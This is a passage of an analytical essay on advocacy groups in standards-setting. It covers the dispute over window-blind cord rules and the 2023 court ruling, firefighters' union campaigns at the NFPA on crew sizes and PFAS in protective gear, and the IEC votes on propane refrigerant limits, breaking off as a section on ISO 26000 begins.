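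The 2018 edition of the standard required only "stock" blinds, which are made before anyone orders them, to have no operating cord, a cord of at most 8 inches or one that a child can't reach. "Custom" blinds, which are made to order, could keep long cords. By default these cords could be no more than 40 per cent of the blind's height, but customers could usually change that when ordering. The limit also applied only when the blind was lowered. CPSC calculated that a 60-inch blind with a permitted 24-inch cord could have 84 inches of cord hanging down when raised.

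The Retail Industry Leaders Association, or RILA (2016), also objected to the split, arguing that a standard should follow the data on hazards, not the way a product is sold. Its members had a commercial interest, since many sell stock blinds, but they were right that a cord is no less dangerous on a custom blind. Custom blinds made up about 44 per cent of units sold and a larger share of revenue, so the exemption protected the more lucrative part of the business.

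### A text that nobody voted on

One safeguard for custom blinds is a rigid shroud, a hard tube that encloses the cord. From March to December 2018, a task group that included CPSC staff wrote tests to make sure a child could not bend or twist the tube. The group agreed on the wording, and WCMA sent it to the members but did not put it to a vote. In August 2019, WCMA said it had paused its revision because of a new Canadian regulation but would still put the shroud text to a vote. It repeated the promise in November, but CPSC staff were still asking for the vote in September 2021.

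On 7 January 2022, CPSC proposed to apply the requirements for stock blinds to custom ones. Later that month, WCMA presented its own revision, with shroud tests and a ban on free-hanging cords. CPSC staff had already spent three years asking for a vote on text that everyone in the task group had accepted. The timing is the strongest evidence in this case that regulatory pressure led WCMA to act after negotiation had failed.

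The new draft still allowed continuous loops if a tension device held them taut. CPSC knew of 25 deaths on loops that had no working tension device. In another case, a child got their head through a loop even though a professional had fixed the device to the wall. The draft also allowed retractable systems that exposed up to 36 inches of cord. CPSC staff, the Consumer Federation of America, Parents for Window Blind Safety and Pollack-Nelson's firm all voted against it. WCMA held a second ballot without resolving CPSC's objections, and the standard came out in December 2022.

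### Cost and people who need a cord

CPSC's commissioners had voted 4–0 in November for a binding rule on custom blinds. They estimated that it would cost a household as little as $24 about every ten years, or 5 per cent of the price of replacing all its custom blinds. Manufacturers thought this far too low. One comment said that making a particular product cordless would reduce the largest available size and add $105 per blind, or over $1,000 for a household with ten.

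The change to stock blinds offers a rough test of the cost argument. Some prices doubled after 2018, yet sales rose, so the market did not collapse. This does not show that customers were happy to pay more, because they had few corded stock blinds left to choose from. It is also hard to use cost to defend a standard that made the cheaper blinds cordless first and left cords on products that can sell for $5,000.

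The argument about disability deserves more weight. A person who uses a wheelchair or has only one usable hand may be unable to push up the bottom rail of a tall cordless blind. A motor solves the problem but needs a power source. People with disabilities are also part of the affected public, but none of the nine petitioners was a disability organisation. The 2018 standard allowed longer cords for accessibility, but it also let customers with no such need order them. CPSC found a better compromise after hundreds of people asked it to permit more designs. Its final rule also allowed retractable systems worked by a wand, with at most 12 inches of exposed cord, and loops with a built-in restraining device. CPSC said people could operate these designs with one hand.

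### The 2023 ruling

The Window Covering Manufacturers Association challenged the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule in court and won a stay in January 2023, before the rule took effect. Consumer and parents' groups filed a brief defending the rule, according to Public Citizen's *Window Covering Manufacturers Ass'n v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. A federal appeals court struck down the rule that September in an opinion by Judge Pan (*Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, 2023).

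The court agreed with CPSC on the point that had divided the committee for two decades. CPSC had good evidence that the voluntary standard was inadequate, including the 2022 revision, and was entitled to aim at eliminating the risk and not just reducing it. The rule fell on three other grounds:

- CPSC had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of benefits, although it could have removed the personal details.
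- It had calculated the cost of changing custom blinds from the prices of stock blinds.
- It had given the industry 180 days to comply, against the advice of 401 commenters and its own staff, on the word of one manufacturer who called that "more than sufficient".

CPSC could probably have avoided all three mistakes. Its staff had recommended a deadline of one or two years and thought the delay would make little difference to safety, because people keep their old blinds for years anyway.

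The first ground also shows how differently the law treats the two sides. Manufacturers got the rule annulled partly because they could not see the regulator's data. When the advocates complained in 2011 that they could not see the manufacturers' research, they could only appeal to ANSI or leave.

### The position today

Custom blinds are again subject only to the voluntary standard. Manufacturers had until 1 June 2024 to comply with its 2022 edition, as Window + Door's *Window Covering Safety* noted. The court sent the rule back to CPSC, which does not appear to have resumed work on it by early December 2026. A new rule on blinds seems unlikely for now. President Trump removed the agency's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and that August CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) announced the withdrawal of several other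 proposals.

Stock blinds have firmer protection. A second rule from 2022, which the court case did not affect, treats a stock blind that violates the 2018 requirements on operating cords as a "substantial product hazard". CPSC's *Window Coverings 15j Rule FAQs* explains that companies must report such blinds, CPSC can order refunds, and customs must refuse them entry. Because the rule refers to the 2018 edition, WCMA cannot undo this protection by weakening a later one. CPSC still enforces the rule, and in September 2025 it announced a recall of blinds sold on Amazon (*Persilux Brand Zebra Blinds Recalled Due to Strangulation and Entanglement Hazards*, 2025).

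Canada's binding rules also cover custom blinds, but authorities delayed enforcement for a year after the industry objected, according to the Consumers Council of Canada's *Unsafe window blinds still found five years after new rules*. CTV News reported that a Canadian company recalled made-to-order blinds in July 2026 after selling about 6,500 that broke the rules.

### Influence inside and outside the committee

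The advocates demanded the removal of accessible cords, but CPSC staff had made a similar demand by 2001. The advocates' work on the committee in 2010 and 2011 did not get the demand into the draft. The draft changed for stock blinds only after the petition, and that change stayed in the published standard and then became enforceable. For custom blinds, the demand was partly met in 2022, over the advocates' negative votes.

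The blinds that shops sell have changed a great deal, but the incident figures up to 2021 are not enough to establish how many lives this has saved. CPSC identified 49 incidents involving stock blinds from 2009 to 2017 and only one from 2018 to 2021. Incidents known to involve custom blinds also fell, from 34 to two, although those blinds could still have long cords. The main reason may be that CPSC could not tell which type of blind was involved in 38 of the 41 later incidents. Many older blinds were also still on people's windows.

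Courtney Griffin of the Consumer Federation of America (2023) said after the ruling that the voluntary process had "failed children and their families for over two decades". WCMA called the standard a success that had significantly reduced incidents. Griffin's criticism is more accurate for custom blinds than for stock blinds, for which the committee eventually wrote requirements that CPSC considered adequate.

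The petition is the advocates' most convincing achievement. CPSC staff had asked for shorter cords for more than a decade, but the agency began work on a rule only after the parents' and consumer groups petitioned for one. Retailers and cheaper cordless designs might have brought about the 2018 change anyway, but probably later. Sitting on the committee let the advocates see drafts early and put their objections on record, which must have helped them argue that the standard was inadequate. But they didn't have enough votes to block a draft, and they couldn't put their own text to a vote.

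## Firefighters' unions in the US fire-safety standards body

Unlike the advocates in the window-blind dispute, American firefighters can sometimes outvote their opponents. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that insurers founded in 1896, writes standards for firefighters' clothing and crew sizes. Its members vote on disputed points at an open meeting. The International Association of Fire Fighters (IAFF), a union with over 334,000 members in the United States and Canada in 2023, can send thousands of people to that meeting. In 2001 it used those numbers to win a standard on crew sizes and response times. Twenty years later it could not get the NFPA to drop a laboratory test that, in the union's view, forced firefighters to wear harmful chemicals.

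### How the NFPA decides

Volunteer committees write the NFPA's standards and revise each one every three to five years. Engineered Systems' *NFPA Seeks Technical Committee Members* lists nine interest categories for members: manufacturers, users, installers, insurers, enforcing authorities, testing laboratories, labour, consumers and special experts. Under the usual limit, no category can hold more than a third of a committee's seats. A union delegate normally counts as labour, while a fire department that buys protective clothing can count as a user. The union therefore can't fill a committee with its own delegates, and many of the firefighters on a committee may not represent the union.

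A revision takes about two years, according to PHCPPros' *NFPA's New Regulations for Standards Development*. Anyone can propose a change. The committee publishes a draft, considers comments and publishes a second draft, which members can challenge at a technical meeting. A Standards Council then hears appeals and decides whether to issue the standard.

Anyone at the meeting can speak, usually for three minutes, but only members who attend in person can vote. Officials at the Orlando meeting explained that this vote is a recommendation to the Standards Council, which also considers the rest of the record (NFPA, 2024). Turnout is small. A contested vote in Orlando on inspecting smoke dampers went 205 to 129, and a vote on the code for fuel stations went 128 to 73 (NFPA, 2026). An organisation that can pay for a few hundred members to attend therefore has a good chance of winning.

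Between revisions, anyone can ask for an interim amendment, which is faster but harder to win. The membership does not vote on it. Instead, the NFPA requires three quarters of the committee's voting members to agree that the change has technical merit, and three quarters to agree that it is an emergency.

### The steel industry's 230 recruits

In 1980, the steel industry showed how a determined group could take over the members' vote. Indian Head, which made plastic tubing for electrical wires, wanted the NFPA's electrical code to allow its product as well as steel tubing. An NFPA panel had approved the proposal, which a simple majority of members at the annual meeting could then add to the code.

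Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel tubing, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied alone brought 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

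The NFPA's board rejected Indian Head's appeal, finding that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Indian Head then sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected Allied's claim that antitrust law protected its conduct as political lobbying. In the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court accepted that people may round up supporters to win an election, but did not extend that freedom to "economically interested persons" setting private standards.

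The ruling gives companies a strong reason not to pack a meeting against a competitor, but it does less for a consumer group outvoted in the same way, because the group has no lost sales to sue over. The jury found that Allied had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic tubing was unsafe, and there was some scientific reason to fear toxic fumes in high-rise fires. Allied's recruits could conceivably have voted for the safer outcome, but few had the documents they needed to judge which outcome was safer.

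### Crew sizes and response times

The IAFF wanted a national minimum for how many firefighters a city sends to a fire and how soon they arrive. City councils had no agreed measure of either, so they mostly argued about what the service cost. NFPA 1710, which applies to departments with paid staff, calls for at least four firefighters on each engine. The first engine should arrive within four minutes of setting out and the full team for a house fire within eight, in at least 90 per cent of cases.

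The union had fought over crew size before. In 1992 it supported a recommendation, in another NFPA standard, that at least four people assemble before anyone enters a burning building. The fire chiefs' association and the National Volunteer Fire Council opposed it, according to a history by the IAFF. The chiefs, who would have to manage the larger crews, later sided with the union, and their board voted to support 1710, according to IAFF's *IAFC Supports NFPA 1710*.

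The vote was in Anaheim, California, on 16 May 2001. Firehouse's *NFPA Approves 1710 Standard For Staffing Career Units* reports that the union and the chiefs both "packed the hall with supporters". Fire Engineering's *NFPA 1710 Passes by 10:1 Margin; IAFF Developing Implementation Strategy* gives the union's account, in which more than 2,600 of its members voted in unison and won by ten to one after a two-hour debate. American City & County's *New fire safety standard faces opposition* gives the result as 2,200 to 500, so either the union overstated its turnout or the magazine's figure is too low. On either count, the opponents would have had a good chance of winning without the union members' votes, which makes the union's influence easier to establish than in most standards disputes.

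Mayors, city managers and county executives led the opposition to the standard. They feared higher costs and lawsuits against cities that missed its targets. Firehouse's *NFPA 1710* reports that they also called it an unfunded mandate and objected to a private association deciding how a city should run its fire service. Some fire chiefs, mainly in western states, opposed it too.

The cities had a reasonable case about representation. Residents benefit when more firefighters arrive sooner, but they also pay for them, and they elect the mayor, not the union's president. The IAFF also had an economic interest, since larger crews mean more jobs for its members. But a firefighter on a crew of three bears a physical risk that a city manager does not.

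The League of California Cities, joined by national associations of cities, mayors and counties, appealed to the Standards Council (Fire Engineering's *Organizations Urge Rejection of NFPA 1710 and 1720*). In July 2001 the Council issued the standard anyway, but added a clause on equivalency (Fire Engineering's *NFPA Decision*). Such clauses let a department use another method if it performs at least as well. The League later asked ANSI to withdraw its approval of 1710, but ANSI refused.

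The demand therefore reached the published standard almost intact. The standard's effect on practice is harder to measure, because a city can ignore 1710 unless a law or contract requires it, and many departments still send out crews of three. The clearest sign of an effect is SAFER, a federal grant programme that has paid firefighters' wages since 2005 with the stated aim of helping departments meet 1710 and the matching standard for volunteers. 1710 gave Congress a target to fund, though Congress might have funded firefighters without it.

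There is also good evidence that crew size matters. In 2010, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal research agency, published the results of timed experiments at a mock house fire. Crews of four finished the 22 tasks about 25 per cent faster than crews of three, and about 30 per cent faster than crews of two. The union and the chiefs' association were partners in the research. The experiments did not measure how many lives a fourth firefighter saves, or whether a city could save more lives by spending the money on smoke alarms.

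### A test for a layer that sees no sunlight

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that resist water and heat and hardly break down in nature. Some may raise cholesterol and the risk of kidney or testicular cancer, according to the federal health agency, as summarized in Bloomberg Law's *Effort to Rid Fire Gear of ‘Forever Chemicals’ Fails Key Vote* (2021). A firefighter's coat has an outer shell, a moisture barrier in the middle and a thermal liner nearest the skin. Manufacturers have used PFAS to make the shell repel water and form the film in the barrier.

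In 2020, researchers at the University of Notre Dame found large amounts of PFAS in the clothing and signs that the chemicals moved from the barrier to the liner with use. How much enters the body is still uncertain. In 2022 the union added 469 people to its memorial, 348 of whom had died of occupational cancer. These deaths explain why firefighters feel strongly, but they don't show how many of the cancers came from clothing, because firefighters also breathe smoke.

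Starting with its 2007 edition, the NFPA's clothing standard required the moisture barrier to keep out water after 40 hours under ultraviolet light, a test that only barriers containing PFAS could pass. The NFPA said its standard did not require any particular material. That was true of the wording, but a performance test can rule out every material except one without naming it.

The union's complaint in its later lawsuit, IAFF (2023), says that the NFPA relied for the test on a single unpublished master's thesis from 2000, whose author thanked the clothing manufacturer Lion for making the study feasible, and that a Lion official presented the findings to the NFPA. It adds that barriers containing PFAS also failed in the thesis research. Lion's representative on the committee defended the test by arguing that it reproduced damage found in one make of barrier after two or three years of use.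 The union attributed such damage to heat and wear.

### The failed amendment of 2021

The union was late to the issue. Diane Cotter, whose husband was a firefighter, began campaigning against PFAS in the clothing after his cancer diagnosis in 2014. IAFF members voted to oppose the chemicals only in January 2021, by 1,472 to 4. They also voted to stop taking sponsorship from the chemical industry and from makers of protective equipment that used PFAS, which suggests the union had accepted such money before.

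In June 2021 the IAFF asked for an interim amendment to delete the test. The NFPA received 182 comments, of which 179 were in favour, but the committee rejected the amendment in August. The Standards Council dismissed the union's appeal two weeks later, finding no "clear and substantial basis" to overturn the committee's decision.

Opponents of removing the test agreed that the industry should remove or limit PFAS where possible, according to Fire Engineering's *NFPA Rejects Appeal from IAFF on Firefighter PPE and PFAS*. They worried that dropping the test could allow barriers that leak after a few years, exposing firefighters to hot water or to chemicals at the scene. This was a serious objection because firefighters would bear the risk either way. Several committee members said further research might persuade them to drop the test.

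The NFPA says that only two of about 12 fire-service members supported the amendment, compared with four of the seven manufacturers who voted on it (Merrill, *NFPA calls IAFF lawsuit over PFAS in bunker gear misguided, ill-informed, meritless*). These figures don't fit a simple story of manufacturers defeating firefighters, but they also don't show how many fire-service members wanted to keep the test, because the NFPA grouped those who voted no with those who abstained or did not return a ballot. Most of the fire-service members also did not necessarily speak for the union. A list of protective-clothing committee members in TPG Online Daily names nine firefighter representatives, eight from fire departments and one from the IAFF.

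### The lawsuit and the new edition

In March 2023 the IAFF sued the NFPA, alleging that the NFPA had conspired with Lion and W. L. Gore, which makes moisture barriers, to keep a test that protected the companies' sales. The union also accused the NFPA of unfair business practices and negligence. The complaint showed that Lion had been involved from the beginning and that its representative argued against the amendment in two committees. This is evidence of access and a commercial interest, but not of a secret agreement. In March 2024 the judge dismissed the conspiracy claim because the IAFF had not alleged facts to support it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *IAFF Asks Court to Dismiss All Remaining Claims Against NFPA* (2025).

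Meanwhile, the NFPA was merging the clothing standard into a broader one, NFPA 1970, and the committee's second draft dropped the light test. The union set out to defend the draft at the Orlando meeting in June 2024. The IAFF (2024) reported that its experts had persuaded the chemical company 3M to withdraw a motion that could have delayed publication by up to two years. The transcript shows that an engineer from 3M moved to delete cleaning instructions for breathing equipment. A union delegate on the committee opposed him but offered to help write a narrower amendment. The engineer then urged members to vote against his own motion, which lost by 241 votes to 29.

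Later amendments partly reversed the union's success on the light test by restoring a modified version, as PPE 101, a guidance site on protective clothing, explains. Laboratories now expose all the layers together, so the outer shell shields the barrier from the light as it would in use, and then remove the barrier to test it. This should make it easier for barriers without PFAS to pass. The amendments also replaced an optional "PFAS-FREE" label with one stating a maximum fluorine content, since PFAS contain fluorine.

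NFPA 1970 took effect in September 2024. It restricts a list of substances and requires manufacturers to report total fluorine even if they make no claim about PFAS, but it does not ban PFAS as a group. In October 2025 the union and the NFPA jointly asked the court to dismiss the remaining claims for good. The union said the new standard had resolved the dispute (Bloomberg Law's *New Firefighters’ Gear Standard Resolves Lawsuit, Union Says* (2025)), while the NFPA's president said discovery had shown the claims to be baseless. The lawsuit may have made the committee more willing to change the test, but the NFPA had already opened the standard for revision in 2021, and several members said at the time that they were open to a change.

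State laws go further. Massachusetts will ban the sale of firefighters' protective clothing with intentionally added PFAS from January 2027, and Connecticut from 2028. In *Talking Points for State Legislative Hearings*, Dube (2025) argued for the union that Vermont needed such a law because manufacturers would not act without a deadline. He named chemical manufacturers and the National Association of State Fire Marshals as the leading opponents. State law has also influenced the standard. The optional label's limit of 100 parts of fluorine per million follows California's limit for clothing, according to PPE 101 (2025).

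Fire departments have begun buying PFAS-free gear. In July 2026, firefighters in Quincy, Massachusetts, where the NFPA has its headquarters, received PFAS-free clothing paid for by the city, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Quincy Fire Department Replaces Gear with PFAS Free Equipment* (2026). Carey's *Maine fire department becomes first in state to go PFAS-free* (2026) reports that East Millinocket became the first department in Maine to switch a month later, using a $90,000 grant to equip all 25 of its firefighters. The new test may have made these purchases possible, but in Massachusetts the approaching ban was also a good reason not to buy gear containing PFAS.

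### Why the union won more in 2001

Firehouse counted six years of hearings and revisions in the crew-size campaign, and the union counted ten years of effort, although the final vote was quick. The clothing campaign produced a new edition only three years after the union's request, but the edition compromised on the test and included no general ban on PFAS.

The voting rules explain much of the difference. In Anaheim, each union member who attended had a vote, and a majority was enough to recommend the standard. In 2021 the union needed three quarters of a committee on which it had few delegates, and its supporters' comments did not count as votes. If the union had waited for the regular revision, it could have taken the dispute to a members' meeting, but firefighters would have kept wearing the old clothing until then.

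The union also had stronger allies in 2001 than it had on the clothing committee, where most fire-service members did not vote for the amendment. The fire chiefs' support in Anaheim made it harder to dismiss the standard as a demand for jobs.

A fourth firefighter costs the city money but makes the other three safer. Dropping the light test, by contrast, might have replaced a long-term chemical risk to firefighters with an immediate risk of burns, and in 2021 the union could not yet point to a proven alternative barrier. By June 2024, the union was describing PFAS-free options as nearly ready for the market, and the committee had a draft without the test.

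## Refrigerants: environmental groups and appliance safety limits

Firefighters had to weigh the chemicals in their clothing against the risk of burns. Environmental groups faced a similar conflict over refrigerants, the fluids that carry heat out of fridges and buildings. Most air conditioners have used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are hard to ignite but warm the climate when they leak. Hydrocarbons such as propane barely warm it but burn easily. The refrigerant used in most American air conditioners in 2022 traps 4,260 times as much heat over 20 years as the same weight of carbon dioxide, while propane traps about three times as much, according to Inside Climate News' *International Commission Votes to Allow Use of More Climate-Friendly Refrigerants*.

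Safety standards limit the fire risk by capping the charge, the amount of refrigerant in a cooling circuit. A small charge can't cool a large cabinet or room, so a low cap keeps hydrocarbons out of bigger appliances or makes them more expensive to build. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, wanted higher caps. EIA's *Smarter Standards* (2017) gives the example of the Indian manufacturer Godrej, whose air conditioner needed 585 grams of propane to perform as intended. The European standard Godrej followed allowed 361 grams, so the company redesigned the heat exchanger to need less propane.

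Two international standards set the most important caps, and both caps rose.

| | Shop fridges and freezers | Air conditioners and heat pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | IEC 60335-2-89 | IEC 60335-2-40 |
| Old limit for propane | 150 g | Typically 334 g in an ordinary room |
| New limit for propane | 500 g | Up to 988 g, with extra safeguards |
| Work began | 2014 | 2015 |
| Final vote | 2019, passed after a recount | 2022, unanimous |

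### A committee that kept environmental groups out

IEC, which covers electrical products, works much like CEN, with national committees voting on drafts from expert working groups. The academic chapter *International Electrotechnical Commission* describes the experts on its technical committees as overwhelmingly from the private sector. Few experts came from poorer countries. According to EIA's report, 27 of the 30 experts on shop fridges in 2017 were from developed countries, as were 25 of the 28 working on hydrocarbons in air conditioners.

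A technical panel of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, also examined these committees in 2017. Inside Climate News' *Chinese Factories Want to Make Climate-Friendly Air Conditioners* quotes the panel's finding that few organisations take part and even fewer dominate, because participation is so expensive. The panel concluded that standards would be biased towards whoever paid for the experts. The order of the IEC's work on air conditioners fits this conclusion, as it set up a group for mildly flammable refrigerants, many of them patented by chemical companies, in 2011 but did not start on hydrocarbons until 2015.

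ECOS, the partly EU-funded environmental coalition that mostly just monitors the AI standards, tried to join the IEC's work on appliances as a liaison organisation. Liaison organisations have no vote, and each technical committee decides whom to admit (Wilkes and Ruiz Fuente, 2021, *International standardisation that works for the environment*). The committee turned ECOS down in 2014 and again in 2019. In *The IEC shuts the door to environmental organisations (again!)* (2019), ECOS complained that the committee did not properly justify the second refusal and that only one national body had supported the application. ECOS had a guaranteed place in CENELEC, but the European versions of these standards copied the IEC's charge limits, so that place gave it little say over them.

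### The 2019 vote on shop fridges

A final IEC draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members, the countries that commit to working on the standard, vote yes and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. In April 2019, the 500-gram limit met the first condition with 70.8 per cent but failed the second, because nine of the 35 countries voted no. With one fewer no vote, it would have passed. Garry (2019) lists the nine as Israel, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United States, Serbia and Hungary.

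IEC then discovered that it should not have counted Malaysia's vote. A country that votes no must give technical reasons, and Malaysia had given none, as Battesti (2019) reported. That left eight of 34 votes against, or 23.5 per cent, and the draft passed. Malaysia did not pursue its appeal, and IEC published the standard on 20 June.

Before the vote, ECOS organised a joint letter with other non-profits and several companies. The letter, ECOS's *IEC 60335-2-89 standard* (2019), argued that the old cap stopped manufacturers from using enough refrigerant to reach the cooling capacity they wanted, and warned that a no vote would bring more delay. The margin was so narrow that persuading one national committee would have decided the result, but no committee appears to have said publicly that the letter changed its vote.

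ECOS's *Refrigerators, heat pumps and air conditioning systems could be greener today* (2020) attributes the close result to "chemical lobbies". Marek Zgliczynski, who chaired the subcommittee and worked for the compressor manufacturer Embraco, would not name any lobby and said that each national committee had its own opinions. He was more annoyed by countries that had voted no without helping to write requirements they could accept. The chemical companies also stood to gain from a yes vote, because the same revision raised the limit for mildly flammable refrigerants, including some of their newest products, from 150 to 1,200 grams.

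Garry and Battesti wrote for a website whose publisher, shecco, promoted natural refrigerants and had signed ECOS's letter. But the trade magazine ACHR News also reported the error and the reversal. Its article *IEC Approves Higher Charge Limits for Flammable Refrigerants* describes the refrigeration industry as "excited" about the result, so ECOS was not opposing the whole industry.

### The fire risk and how the tests answered it

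The safety objection was serious. If propane leaks into a closed room, it can form an explosive mixture with the air, and a larger charge can cause a larger explosion. Zgliczynski acknowledged that safety was a concern in the United States and Japan. In *Revisiting Flammable Refrigerants* (2017), the American standards and testing company UL reported continuing concern about air conditioners in particular, because they need larger charges than fridges. When an industry group began updating the North American standard for air conditioners in 2020, the fire service sent it many proposals about flammable refrigerants, according to CPSC (2020).

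The fire service also has a claim to speak for an affected public. Everyone benefits from slower warming, but the risk of an explosion falls on the people who live or work near the appliance and the crews who respond if it catches fire. ECOS and EIA had a good case on the climate, but they had no mandate to speak for those people.

Campaigners and their opponents could each point to commercial interests on the other side. The chemical company Chemours, a spin-off of DuPont, told the US government in 2017 that it could lose its "first mover" advantage to Chinese companies' alternatives. In Type Investigations' *DuPont Spinoff Wanted to Avert Use of Eco Friendly Coolants* (2018), a refrigeration consultant who had worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Chemours of greatly exaggerating the danger of hydrocarbons. The company's own newer refrigerants can burn too, according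 to the article. But neither side's motives are evidence of how often an appliance would leak or catch fire.

The EU paid for some of that evidence through LIFE FRONT, a three-year project that ended in June 2020. Shecco led it, and the partners were ECOS, the German consultancy HEAT and three manufacturers of heat pumps or refrigerated cabinets. One task was to find out how large the holes in leaking systems are, because a larger hole lets gas escape faster and gives it less time to disperse. Koegelenberg (2020) reports that the project gathered more than 1,000 data points to replace the worst-case assumptions behind the existing limits. An engineer from the Belgian retailer Colruyt said at the project's final webinar that, in his experience, most leaks were very small and people usually caused the larger ones.

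The partners also tested prototypes. A refrigerated cabinet holding 500 grams of propane had a fire risk several times lower than the background risk from causes such as electrical faults, according to Cooling Post's *Report claims low risk for flammable refrigerants*. The partners who supplied the prototypes had designed them to limit the risk, so the result shows only that a carefully built appliance can be safe at the higher limit.

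IEC's committees took the same view and tied the higher limits to design. For shop fridges, IEC (2019) lists additional requirements for circuits with more than 150 grams. Zgliczynski said that risk assessments had found an appliance built to these requirements safer than one built under the old cap. For air conditioners, the foreword to the new edition, IEC (2022), links larger charges to tighter pipework and to fans that can disperse leaked gas before it builds up. A manufacturer can also fit shut-off valves so that only part of the charge can escape, and the standard includes a method for calculating that part.

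LIFE FRONT's recommendations came out in May 2020, too late for the vote on shop fridges and only three months before IEC circulated its draft on air conditioners. IEC's working group had been developing that draft since 2015, so LIFE FRONT probably did more to support the new approach than to create it.

### Air conditioners and the role of governments

In October 2016, the countries in the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down HFCs. At the same meeting they adopted a decision, proposed by China, on the safety standards that were hindering the phase-down. The decision (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXVIII/4*) set up an expert task force to work with IEC so that the rules for all classes of flammable refrigerant would be revised together, through a "fair, inclusive and scientifically sound approach". It named the air-conditioner standard and aimed to finish the revisions by the end of 2018.

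China had a direct interest because the UN had spent over $60 million converting 18 Chinese production lines to propane, enough to make 7 million air conditioners a year. ECOS spoke at the workshop that the decision called for, and EIA lobbied governments to keep up the pressure. Countries could instruct their officials to talk to their national standards bodies, which neither ECOS nor EIA could do.

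When IEC circulated the draft in August 2020, EIA urged countries to support it. Of the 24 participating members that voted for or against, only Japan and Malaysia voted no, according to Garry (2020). The working group's convenor, Asbjørn Vonsild, said the maximum for very large rooms would stay at about 1 kilogram per circuit. The draft changed the limit for ordinary rooms, where a ceiling-mounted unit in a 20-square-metre room could hold only 334 grams.

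Before the final vote, ECOS published a letter, *Eleven groups call for positive vote on FDIS IEC 60335-2-40* (2022). Besides environmental organisations, the signatories included HEAT and Refrigerants, Naturally!, an initiative of companies that use natural refrigerants. In late April 2022, about two dozen national experts approved the standard in a closed vote, and IEC refused to give details. Since the vote was unanimous, the letter can hardly have decided it. Writing for ECOS in *New international standard raises limits on natural refrigerants*, Koronen (2022) says the committee developed the standard "without the participation of civil society stakeholders".

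### A seat on the American committee

EIA did get a seat in the United States but had less success there. UL's standard had allowed up to 1 kilogram of propane in some air conditioners. The EPA judged the fire risk "minimal" if people installed the units according to the standards, and it approved propane for air conditioners in a rule that took effect in May 2015. Two months later, UL cut its limit to 114 grams.

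The new figure came from a worst case in which an air conditioner quickly leaks all its propane inside an unventilated closet with an open flame, such as a water heater's. That could happen to a window unit stored for the winter, but not to a split system fixed to a living-room wall. In a peer-reviewed study, Daniel Colbourne estimated that a split system with 400 grams of propane had a 1 in 100 million chance of catching fire over ten years. Colbourne later became LIFE FRONT's lead technical expert, so one specialist was responsible for much of the campaigners' evidence.

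Inside Climate News found that UL's main committee was mostly air-conditioner manufacturers and their suppliers, with no chemical companies. But DuPont had four people on the subcommittee whose report recommended the cut, more than any other company except UL. Mark Roberts of EIA joined the main committee after the cut and appealed against it in October 2016, with a Chinese and a European manufacturer. Members of a related technical committee then voted him off, apparently for lacking "technical expertise", and Roberts said he lost his place on the main committee as a result. He blamed the influence of chemical companies. UL did not respond to a question about the vote, but said that someone else from EIA had since joined the committee.

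The appeal did not restore the old limit. In 2022, the head of the American heat-pump company Gradient said US safety standards had still prevented him from using propane. EIA had a seat and industry allies but still lost. IEC kept ECOS out but adopted much of what the campaigners wanted. Support from governments and a large enough part of the industry seems to have mattered more than a place on the committee.

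### What the campaigners added

Greenpeace probably had the largest effect, through the market and long before these votes. In 1992, when the major manufacturers were not interested, it persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to make fridges that used isobutane, and helped it find customers. More than a billion fridges worldwide now use isobutane. Manufacturers had decades of experience with hydrocarbons before they asked for higher limits, and the campaign may have led to some of the industry's later support. But hydrocarbons are cheap and free of patents, so manufacturers might eventually have turned to them without Greenpeace.

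ECOS and EIA are harder to credit with the changes in 2019 and 2022. They demanded higher limits, but so did manufacturers and the Chinese government. EIA published its first report on the subject in 2016, after both IEC working groups had started. Experts appointed by national committees wrote the new limits, and the 2019 limits reached publication only because Malaysia had not given its reasons. ECOS and EIA helped to produce public test data and kept raising the issue with governments, which may have saved some time, but IEC would probably have raised the limits without them.

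The effect of the higher limits on what people buy is uncertain. Hydrocarbon cabinets had already spread under the 150-gram cap, because manufacturers could put several small circuits in one cabinet. The higher limits are voluntary until countries adopt them, and adoption has been slow. In early 2025, India was still consulting on a modified version of the 2022 air-conditioner standard (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2025), although IEC had already replaced that edition. In the United States, a May 2026 rule change gave makers of most equipment several more years to move away from the most damaging HFCs, McKenna (2026) reported in *EPA Rollbacks Could Raise AC, Refrigeration Costs, Not Promised Savings*.

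Even if a country adopts a higher limit, its factories may still make few propane air conditioners. In 2020, China's converted production lines made propane air conditioners at about 1 per cent of their capacity. A UN report had listed safety standards as a key reason for the low output, but officials at one factory also cited weak demand and new Chinese rules on energy efficiency.

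## ISO 26000: a committee with equal seats for labour, consumers and campaigners

The IEC committee on appliances could turn ECOS away because its members chose whom to admit. By contrast, when ISO, which covers most subjects outside electrical engineering, wrote its social responsibility standard between 2005 and 2010, it created separate categories of seats for workers, consumers and campaign groups, alongside those for industry and government. The standard, ISO 26000, advises organisations of every kind on matters such as human rights, working conditions and the treatment of customers.

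ISO 26000 is only guidance, and companies cannot be certified to it. In 2018, ISO published a workplace safety standard that allows certification, ISO 45001. An ordinary ISO committee wrote it, despite objections from trade unions and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and workers jointly set labour standards.

### How ISO arranged the seats

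The idea for ISO 26000 came from ISO's committee on consumer policy, where consumer organisations were worried about how multinational companies affected people's lives and work. An advisory group surveyed existing initiatives around the world, and a 2004 conference recommended going ahead, according to *Developing the future ISO SR 26000 Standard* (2007), a briefing by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinationals.

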